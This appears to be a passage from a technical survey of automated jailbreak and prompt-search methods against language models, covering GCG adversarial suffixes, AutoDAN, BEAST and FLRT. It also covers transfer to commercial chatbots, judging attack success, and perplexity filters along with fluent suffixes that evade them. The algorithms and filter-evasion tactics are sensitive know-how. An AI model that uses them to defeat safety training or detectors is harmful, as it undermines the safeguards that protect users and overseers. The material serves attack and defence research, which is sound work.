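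Their other change applies to prompt tokens as well. AutoPrompt computes the gradient with the current token in place. ARCA puts k randomly chosen tokens v_1, …, v_k in that position, computes the gradient for each, and ranks the vocabulary by the average:

e_v · (1/k) Σ_j ∇f(e_{v_j})

Jones and colleagues suggest two reasons why averaging might help. It makes the estimate less variable, and it may make the estimate more accurate across the whole vocabulary, because a first-order approximation gets worse with distance from the point where it was made.

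The earlier example illustrates the second reason. The gradients of xy are (1, 1) at the current token, (0, 3) at A and (1.4, 1.5) at B, and their average is about (0.8, 1.83). This average gives estimated changes of −0.23 for A and +1.13 for B, compared with true changes of −1 and +1.1. The ranking is now correct because the average includes the gradient at A, where the score depends heavily on the second coordinate, which is zero for A. In a real search, the program samples only a small part of the vocabulary, so it rarely has the gradient at the token it is evaluating.

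Jones and colleagues tested the averaging by fixing the output and searching only for a prompt. The exact-probability term then does not affect the ranking, so they attribute any advantage over AutoPrompt to the averaging. They took 992 toxic phrases of one to three tokens from online comments and tried to make GPT-2 produce each one, using prompts of two to eight tokens that shared no tokens with the phrase. Each method had five attempts per phrase. Both ARCA and AutoPrompt tested 32 candidates per step, and ARCA also averaged 32 gradients.

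Every method failed more often than it succeeded on three-token phrases, some of which the model may be unable to produce from any prompt. The researchers therefore also calculated success rates on only the phrases that at least one attempt by any method had produced. On three-token phrases, this rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt, and 4% for an attack based on the Gumbel-softmax. The Gumbel-softmax result is consistent with the earlier difficulties with relaxation on BERT. ARCA and AutoPrompt, which both tested real tokens, did far better, and averaging gave ARCA twice AutoPrompt's success rate.

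### Direction and step length

Averaging deals with the fact that the gradient changes from place to place. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, criticise a different property of the estimate, which is that a dot product combines direction with length:

(e_v − e_i) · ∇f = ‖e_v − e_i‖ ‖∇f‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the step to the new token and the gradient. The length of the gradient is the same for every candidate at a position, so the ranking depends on the angle and the length of the step. A token in a poor direction can outrank one in a good direction if it is further from the current token.

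For example, A gets a higher estimate than B because the step to A is 3.5 times as long, even though it is about 72 degrees away from the gradient and the step to B is only about 6 degrees away. Favouring long steps is a problem because the first-order approximation is generally least accurate far from the current token.

Xu and colleagues propose ranking by the cosine of the angle first. The cosines are 0.32 for A and 0.99 for B, so B ranks higher. But the cosine alone ignores how far a token would move the prompt. A token at (1.1, 1.1) would have a perfect cosine of 1 but would raise the score by only 0.21. Xu and colleagues therefore use the cosine to make a shortlist, then favour the tokens on it with larger dot products.

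HotFlip already included a correction for length, but measured it in one-hot coordinates rather than embedding space. Inserting or deleting a character shifts all the later characters in the word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treated each insertion or deletion as a series of N swaps and divided the estimate by √(2N), the length of the combined change. Every single swap has length √2 in these coordinates, whichever characters it involves. The correction therefore makes insertions and deletions comparable with swaps, but it doesn't account for the distance between two embeddings.

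Another option is to subtract a penalty for distance. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, wanted to draw varied texts from a probability distribution rather than find a single best one. Their program takes a gradient step from the current embedding and proposes tokens according to how close they are to the point it reaches. If f is the logarithm of a text's probability (up to a constant), then the log-probability of proposing token v is, again up to a constant,

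½ (e_v − e_i) · ∇f − ‖e_v − e_i‖² / (2α)

where α is the step size. The first term is half the gradient estimate, and the second grows with the square of the distance. With the numbers from the example and α = 1, the program would propose B about nine times as often as A. It then computes the true probability of the proposed text and uses it to decide whether to accept the change.

The final test is still necessary with these corrections. If the score in the example had been x + y instead of xy, the gradient at (1, 1) would be the same, and so would every ranking based on it. But the estimates of +1 for A and +0.9 for B would now be correct, so A would be the better choice, while the cosine and the distance penalty would both still favour B. A forward pass on each candidate distinguishes the two cases, which the gradient at the current token cannot do.

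## Greedy coordinate gradient: searching for a suffix that changes the output

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for making a chatbot comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Until then, people had written most such attacks, known as jailbreaks, by hand. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens. It searches for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its reply with a chosen string.

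### The target and the loss

The search works in the same way for a harmless target. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot in English how to boil an egg, and a researcher wants a suffix that makes it reply in German. The researcher chooses the opening of a German reply, such as "Gern! So kocht man ein Ei:", as the target. If x is the complete input, including the request and the suffix, and y_1, …, y_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

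L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

One forward pass over the input and the target together gives every term of this sum, so testing a suffix takes one pass.

For example, suppose the target is the first four tokens of a German reply to an English question. The model gives the first token a probability of only 0.0001, because people rarely answer an English question in German. Once the reply has begun in German, the model gives the other three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is about 10, of which the first token contributes 9.2. If a suffix raised the first token's probability to 0.7, the loss would fall to 1.2. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would then produce the whole target.

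The loss depends only on the opening of the response. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete answer as the target, but a request has many possible answers, and the model might give the chosen one a low probability. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to a single request. A target of just "Sure" would be too short, because the search could find a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke. They chose an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. The German target mentions the egg for the same reason.

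The method relies on the model continuing as it began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much the opening matters, using 330 harmful instructions. Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never giving harmful replies to doing so more than half the time. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, which are the ones GCG targets.

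In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why training might have this effect. They measured the probability that two base models gave to each successive token of a reply, and found that it rose sharply after the first few tokens for both refusals and harmful answers. A base model therefore already predicts most of a refusal well once the refusal has begun, which leaves training little to correct at later positions and makes the opening a convenient place to intervene. They also found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, so the opening is not the only place to intervene.

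### One step of the search

The search starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. Each step has five parts:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, use the gradient estimate to shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
3. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
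4. Run the model on every copy and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, k = 256 and B = 512. The shortlists therefore contain 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. A run of 500 steps takes 256,000 forward passes to test candidates, plus 500 backward passes. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used a longer GCG search to recover a prompt from a model's output, testing 700 candidates in each of 700 steps, for about 490,000 forward passes.

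Calculating the gradient adds little computation to each step. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count it as equivalent to about three forward passes, which is less than 1% of the computation in a step that tests 512 candidates. The program samples uniformly from each shortlist, so the token with the best estimate is no more likely to enter a copy than the one ranked 256th.

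The published algorithm also does not compare the best copy with the suffix it replaces. If every sampled swap raises the loss, the algorithm accepts the one that raises it least. This can undo progress, but it can also move the search out of a local optimum.

While AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step, GCG compares swaps from the whole suffix. Suppose that the current loss is 10.0 and that a step of GCG tests these four swaps:

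| Position of the swap | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 17 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

GCG keeps the swap at position 11, which has the lowest measured loss. If AutoPrompt had chosen position 3 and tested the same two tokens there, the loss would have gone no lower than 9.7. When a position already holds a good token, AutoPrompt can use a step on it without finding an improvement.

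When the program converts its tokens back into text, the model's tokenizer may split that text differently, so that the model receives different tokens from the ones the search tested. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) avoid this by converting each candidate to text and back, and rejecting it if the tokens change.

### One suffix for many requests and models

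A suffix that produces a German reply about eggs may do nothing for a question about trains. To find one that works more widely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests, each with its own target:

L(s) = Σ_j L_j(x_j, s)

Here, s is the shared suffix and x_j is request j. The program scales the requests' gradients to the same length before adding them, so that no single request dominates the shortlists. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest total loss.

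The search begins with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with every request. Adding requests gradually also saves computation, because each candidate suffix needs a forward pass for every current request. With 25 requests and 512 candidates, a single step takes 12,800 passes.

The sum can also include losses from several models, in the hope that the suffix will work on others too. If the models share a vocabulary, their gradients have entries for the same tokens, so the program can add them directly.

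### The 2023 experiments

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. They wrote some examples by hand and used a language model without safety restrictions to generate more. An attack succeeded if the target model output the exact string or made a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction.

They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's replies. For comparison, they ran PEZ, AutoPrompt and an attack based on the Gumbel-softmax, all with 20 tokens and 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

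| Task | Model | Gumbel-softmax | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact string | Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 25 | 88 |
| | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Follow an instruction, with a separate suffix for each | Vicuna | 4 | 11 | 95 | 99 |
| | Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 56 |
| Follow new instructions, with one shared suffix | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 98 | 98 |
| | Llama 2 | 1 or less | 1 | 35 | 84 |

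The exact strings test the search most clearly, because nobody has to judge whether the model complied. Both continuous methods failed on every string. GCG succeeded far more often than AutoPrompt with the same number of candidates per step, which suggests that comparing swaps across positions made a large difference.

The researchers optimised the shared suffix on 25 instructions and tested it on 100 others. On Llama 2, it worked on 84% of the new instructions, while suffixes each made for a single instruction worked in only 56% of cases. Optimising for many instructions may have led the search to tokens that weaken refusals in general.

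The result that drew the most attention was that the suffixes transferred to commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. The researchers optimised two suffixes on Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tested the suffixes on 388 instructions. The figures are again percentages.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
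|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The four suffixes in the last row are the three originals and one made by joining them. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to GPT-3.5 worked well because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and so resembled it. They also note that Claude's chat interface appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model. They told the companies about the attack before publishing it and expected the printed examples to stop working.

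A lower loss did not always mean better transfer. During the run on four models, success on other models rose for the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss kept falling. The search was apparently fitting the suffix to details of the four models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern across requests. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3% of the other requests tried. The most widely effective suffix had a loss of 2.04. The study used only 15 suffixes, so these figures could easily change with a larger sample.

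### Judging whether an attack succeeded

Checking for an exact string is easy, but deciding whether a reply complies with an instruction is harder. Many researchers use a rule from Zou and colleagues that counts an attack as a success if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The rule is fast, free and deterministic. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a version with 30 phrases to classify about 215,000 replies.

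The rule can overstate success because a reply may avoid all these phrases and still not provide what the attacker wanted. For example, it may refuse in different words. Xu and colleagues describe replies that begin with the target and then decline to help, and code in which a function has a dangerous name but does something safe. The German suffix could similarly fail if the model wrote the German opening and then switched back to English.

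Replies can also drift off the subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised a shared suffix against two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The models complied, but wrote about subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their replies had average harmfulness scores of 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for refusal phrases could have counted many of these replies as successful attacks. Such a search also miscounts a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies.

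In *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled 300 replies, and the phrase rule agreed with the majority on only 56% of them. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) judged the same GCG attacks first by refusal phrases and then by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assess the content. The success rate on a small Qwen2.5 model was 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On a small Llama 3.2 model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

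Language models are usually better than a list of phrases at judging whether an attack succeeded, but they also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several automatic judges with human labels. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the replies in one dataset. In a harder dataset without outright refusals, people disagreed with more than a third of the *JailbreakBench* judge's decisions to mark a reply as a successful attack. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance, on average, on the unusual replies that attacks tend to produce.

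Success rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often compare rates that measure different things, such as the success of one attempt and of the best of several. If four suffixes each had an independent 30% chance of working, at least one would work 76% of the time. The last row of the transfer table is therefore not directly comparable with the rows above it.

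### Strength on newer models

GCG still works on the kind of model Zou and colleagues designed it for. When Xu and colleagues reran it on three models from 2023 for a 2026 comparison, it succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna-7B, 92% with Mistral-7B and 54% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

GCG mostly succeeds less often on newer models. When Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, only 4% of the AdvBench attacks succeeded, as scored by GPT-4o. On requests for harmful code, the rate was 12.3%. But they used a batch size of 100 and ran 200 steps, so a longer search might have done better. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) gave each attack one hour per run on Llama-3-8B, and GCG had no successes in that time.

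Safety training does not necessarily protect against this kind of search. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests with the original and 67% with the safety-trained version. The researchers suggest that the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which did not prepare the model for the strange token sequences that GCG finds.

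The basic algorithm is also no longer the strongest of its type. *Claudini* (2026) compares how well 33 published token-search methods make a model output random tokens, given equal amounts of computation. Several later variants of GCG did better than the original. AI agents then combined and tuned the published methods, and their best algorithm reached a loss about ten times lower than any existing method reached with automatic tuning. Against an open safety classifier with 20 billion parameters, the agents raised the success rate on new requests from 48% to 80%. A low success rate for the original 2023 algorithm therefore does not show that a model can resist token-level search.

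### Cost compared with other attacks

Even where GCG works, simpler attacks often need less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation different attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, GCG took about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request took 39 trillion, and one that inserts the request into stock templates took 23 trillion.

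The gap grew with model size. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, the computation needed rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the template attack. GCG ran for only 10 steps of 128 candidates each in these experiments, so they do not show what a full search could achieve.

Hofer and colleagues ran GCG for longer on a different task, attacking AI agents that read emails and other documents and can take actions such as sending messages. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. A program checks whether the action took place, which avoids the problem of judging a reply. GCG optimised 15 tokens on either side of the hidden instruction for 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step.

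On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and took about 1.5 hours per search. An attack called TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the injected text, succeeded in 44.6% and took about 0.6 hours. TAP needs no access to the target's weights, although in these tests it relied on GPT-5 to write the text. Searches for a single text meant to work on many tasks took an average of 21.9 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP.

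Hofer and colleagues also tested whether the gradient was helping, by replacing GCG's shortlists with random tokens and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for the gradient version. Most of GCG's success on this task must therefore have come from testing many candidates and keeping the best. The result may not carry over to other targets, where the score may respond more predictably to a change of token.

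### Transfer to newer models

Transfer has weakened the most since 2023. Hofer and colleagues took texts that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models, using only tasks on which the attack had already worked. The texts succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen3 models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7% for texts optimised on many tasks at once.

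TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts on GPT-5, even though it could query the model directly. Some of the fall in success rates since 2023 must therefore come from stronger resistance to attacks in general, not only from GCG's suffixes failing to transfer.

Transfer between open models varies widely. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that suffixes from another open model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and that allowing the search more steps soon stopped helping. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 worked better on a less strictly trained Qwen model than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Even among suffixes produced by the same algorithm on the same model, some worked on many requests and others on few.

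## Keeping attack prompts readable

The prompts that GCG finds rarely look like language. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to make chatbots write specific sentences, most of them harmless. One of their prompts mixed "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota" with brackets and exclamation marks, and Llama-2-7B-Chat replied with a target sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis.

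Searches tend to produce unreadable prompts mostly because readable ones are so rare. Thompson and colleagues' limit for normal text is a cross-entropy of 6 nats per token, so a 12-token prompt within it has a probability of at least e^−72. Since the probabilities of all 12-token prompts add up to one, at most e^72 of them (about 2 × 10^31) can be within the limit. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, that is fewer than one in 10^25 of the possible prompts. A search that starts from random tokens begins far outside this region, and nothing in the score leads it there.

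Gibberish prompts can even score better than natural ones. Cherepanova and Zou ran GCG on 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench. On the Llama 2 models, the gibberish prompts made the target sentences more probable than natural prompts did. Removing a single token from the gibberish prompts reduced their success rate to below 20%, and removing punctuation reduced it to below 3%.

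### Perplexity filters

Gibberish is easy for a defender to detect. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that rejects a prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench instruction, so every instruction passed without a suffix. A second version split the prompt into 10-token chunks and rejected it if any chunk's perplexity was above a threshold.

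Checking chunks can catch a suffix that the average over a long prompt would hide. Suppose 180 tokens of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3 and a 20-token suffix has an average of 12. The whole prompt then averages 3.9, a perplexity of about 49, which looks normal, but the two chunks that contain the suffix still average 12.

Jain and colleagues optimised 20-token suffixes with GCG and tested them on five open chatbots. The chunk filter caught every attack. The whole-prompt filter caught every attack on four of the chatbots and 99% on the fifth. But the filters also flagged ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, an average of 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the chunk filter. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright and suggested using the filters to decide which prompts need further checks.

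An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss. Jain and colleagues tried this by minimising

(1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

where L_target is the usual GCG loss, L_ppl is the logarithm of the perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.1, the 20-token suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 17% passed the chunk filter, and the attack's success rate was 32%. Suffixes of 10 tokens did better, with 32% passing the chunk filter and a success rate of 52%. Larger values of α made the attack ineffective. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers of the time could not achieve both aims at once, whereas they would expect an attack on an image classifier to do so quickly.

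Filters gave attack researchers a practical reason to want readable prompts. An attacker only needs text that the filter accepts, even if nobody can make sense of it. Cardoso and colleagues point out that someone studying a neuron has no filter to get past. That person may want readable text to understand what the neuron responds to, although fluency may or may not help with this.

### Adding a fluency penalty

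The most direct way to get readable prompts is to subtract a fluency penalty from the score, as Jones and colleagues did in ARCA. For a prompt t of n tokens, the search maximises

f(t) − λ C(t)

C(t) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

Here C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy under a language model, usually the model under study. The weight λ is how much score the search will give up to reduce the cross-entropy by 1.

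The effect of a fixed weight depends heavily on the scale of the score. Suppose λ is 3 and a swap raises a feature's activation by a tenth of its maximum but raises the cross-entropy by 1. If the feature's maximum is 100, the activation rises by 10 and the search accepts the swap. If the maximum is 5, the activation rises by 0.5 and the search rejects it. The same weight therefore tends to produce gibberish for the first feature and fluent text that barely activates the second.

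This is less of a problem for attacks, because their loss is also a negative log-probability. Activations vary much more. Cardoso and colleagues found that the strongest activations of sparse autoencoder latents in a corpus are typically much higher in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for targets on a similar scale to the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling. They also used several weights at once in EPO to avoid having to choose one in advance.

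The penalty can also hinder the search. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 latents, most of them difficult, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, higher weights led to lower activations. In ADAPT, their own method, the weight can start near zero and rise along an S-shaped curve as the search proceeds. The user can also set a threshold so that the penalty applies only to cross-entropy above it.

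### AutoDAN: writing from left to right

A penalty for unreadable text affects which prompts the search keeps, but it may not affect which ones it tries. If the program shortlists tokens only by their estimated effect on the attack, the shortlist may contain no token that fits the sentence. Changing a token in the middle of a prompt can also make the text after it less readable.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, addressed both problems by writing the suffix one token at a time, from left to right. The program puts a random token in the next position and improves it in two stages:

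1. It ranks every token v in the vocabulary by w₁g_v + log p(v | text so far), where g_v is the gradient estimate for the target reply, and shortlists the best 512.
2. It runs the model with each shortlisted token in place and computes w₂ log p(target | text so far, v) + log p(v | text so far). It then draws one token at random, favouring those with higher totals.

The program repeats these stages until the same token has ranked first twice, then moves on to the next position. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the attack counts relative to fluency. One forward pass gives log p(v | text so far) for the whole vocabulary, so including fluency in the shortlist takes very little extra compute.

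Because the two terms are added, the attack term has more influence where many tokens would read naturally. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, many words could follow "by" with similar log-probabilities, so the attack term largely decides between them. After "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing". Suppose the attack term favours one token over its rival by 2. After "by", if the log-probabilities are −3.5 for the favoured token and −3 for its rival, the favoured token has the higher total. After "by inject", if they are −7 for the favoured token and −0.05 for "ing", then "ing" has the higher total.

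Zhu and colleagues tested AutoDAN against a perplexity filter with a threshold of 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. They compared it with GCG, both in its original form and with a fluency penalty of fixed weight 0.1. Each suffix was optimised on 25 AdvBench instructions. The table gives the percentage of 25 new instructions on which it worked, judged by checking responses for refusal phrases.

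| Model | Method | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 287,884 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| | GCG with penalty | 1,143 | 86.9 | 21.1 |
| | AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 615,979 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| | GCG with penalty | 287 | 87.2 | 69.6 |
| | AutoDAN | 42 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Pythia-12B | GCG | 8,603 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | GCG with penalty | 484 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
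| | AutoDAN | 63 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The filter stopped every GCG attack but no AutoDAN attacks. A fixed weight can have unpredictable effects even when the scales are similar. With the penalised version of GCG, the filter stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks on Vicuna, but only a fifth or fewer on the other two models. The success rates on Pythia are weak evidence of the attacks' strength, because that model complied with 84% of the instructions without any suffix.

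A stricter perplexity threshold would not have helped much. Ordinary user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, ten times that of the AutoDAN suffixes for Vicuna. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%.

The readable suffixes also transferred better to other models when optimised on a single model. Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and tested them on the 2023 Microsoft Azure versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AutoDAN succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 28.9% of those to GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and 0% for GCG. Some of AutoDAN's suffixes set the request in a fictional city or asked for a reply in Korean. People use similar tactics in handwritten jailbreaks, but the search produced them without any examples.

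### BEAST: sampling likely tokens

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, report that AutoDAN took over an hour per prompt on Vicuna-7B. Their own attack, BEAST, also writes from left to right but does not use gradients. It keeps a beam of k₁ partial suffixes and extends them in three steps:

1. For each suffix in the beam, sample k₂ different next tokens from the model's predictions.
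2. Append each token to its suffix, which gives k₁ × k₂ candidates.
3. Compute the attack loss for every candidate and keep the k₁ with the lowest loss.

The program repeats these steps until the suffixes reach a chosen length, then returns the best suffix it has found at any length. With k₁ = k₂ = 15 and a length of 40 tokens, for example, it would test about 8,800 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run.

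BEAST has no fluency penalty, but its suffixes are fairly readable because it only tries tokens sampled from the model's predictions, most of which fit the preceding text. Raising k₂ gives the attack more options but brings in less likely tokens, so the text can move further from what the model would normally write. BEAST ignores a token's probability after sampling it, so an odd token can displace a natural one if it gives a slightly lower loss. AutoDAN uses the probability again when it makes its final choice.

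When each attack had one minute per prompt, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 46% for the best alternative. With ten seconds per prompt, it succeeded on 66%. Sadasivan and colleagues judged success by checking five replies to each prompt for refusal phrases, so these figures may be too high.

Both AutoDAN and BEAST leave earlier tokens unchanged once they have moved on, although BEAST's beam keeps some alternatives open. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, combined BEAST's way of proposing tokens with the freedom to edit any part of the prompt. To produce a candidate, their program makes one of four random edits:

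- delete a token
- insert a token
- swap a token for another
- add a token at the end.

For every edit except deletion, it samples several tokens from a language model's predictions and picks one of them at random.

Changing the length of the prompt lets the program make edits that swaps alone cannot. For example, it can replace a two-token word with a one-token word by swapping one token and deleting the other. The search can still get stuck in a local optimum, because the intermediate prompt has to score well enough to be kept. Cardoso and colleagues later used the same kinds of edit for activation maximisation. In their implementation of EPO, half the edits were swaps guided by the gradient, a fifth were swaps sampled from the model's predictions, and the rest were split equally between insertions and deletions.

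### Detecting readable attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini models, reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity, so a filter may flag them by mistake.

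In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for a signal that could identify attacks when perplexity does not. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST and two other attacks, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar range of perplexities. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity ranked an attack above a harmless prompt only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is largely because they matched the perplexities of the two sets, so the result doesn't measure how well a perplexity filter would work on everyday traffic.

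One detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It compares the entropy at each token with the typical level in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It keeps a running total of the differences, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm if it gets too high. This method ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 88% of the time.

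Attack suffixes tended to keep the entropy high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from, as AutoDAN has after "by" but not after "by inject". Fluent text can therefore pass a perplexity filter and still have an unusual statistical pattern.

### How well cross-entropy measures fluency

The penalty and the filters both depend on cross-entropy or perplexity matching what people find natural. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared cross-entropy with human judgement in *ContextBench*, a set of tasks for testing methods that find fluent prompts to activate chosen latents or change a model's output. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from 0 to 5, drawn in equal numbers from GPT-4o and three versions of EPO. The rank correlation between the average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean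 that the two orders matched exactly.

This is strong evidence that cross-entropy can separate natural sentences from garbled ones. It is weaker evidence that cross-entropy can detect small differences in quality, because a set that includes both GPT-4o's writing and the results of token-by-token search probably covers a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Cross-entropy is least reliable as a measure of readability when it is very low, because repetition lowers it. Once a text has repeated a token several times, the model gives a high probability to another repeat. If the first three tokens of a 12-token prompt have negative log-probabilities of 10, 5 and 1, and the nine repeats after them have 0.1 each, the average is 1.4, far below the 3.7 typical of natural text of this length. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of automated auditing, ran a version of FLRT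 without its perplexity penalty, partly because the penalty encouraged repetition instead of preventing it.

Graham and colleagues therefore set a lower limit as well as an upper one, accepting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They based this range on human-written text, but the upper limit is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, nine times the threshold of Zhu and colleagues' filter, although the two studies computed perplexity with different models. Graham and colleagues also note that cross-entropy favours generic sentences.

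Another problem is that a small spelling mistake can matter more than a change of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A misspelling may help a defender flag an attack prompt, but a researcher studying a neuron may not want the search to avoid misspellings. Thompson and colleagues found a neuron that responds to "exmaple", which a strong fluency penalty would have made harder to discover.

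Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity to detect machine-written text. Detection became worse, especially for languages other than English, when GPT-Neo was replaced with GPT-2, which was trained on narrower, more English-centred text. A prompt search that uses an English-centred model for its penalty may likewise steer away from natural text in other languages.

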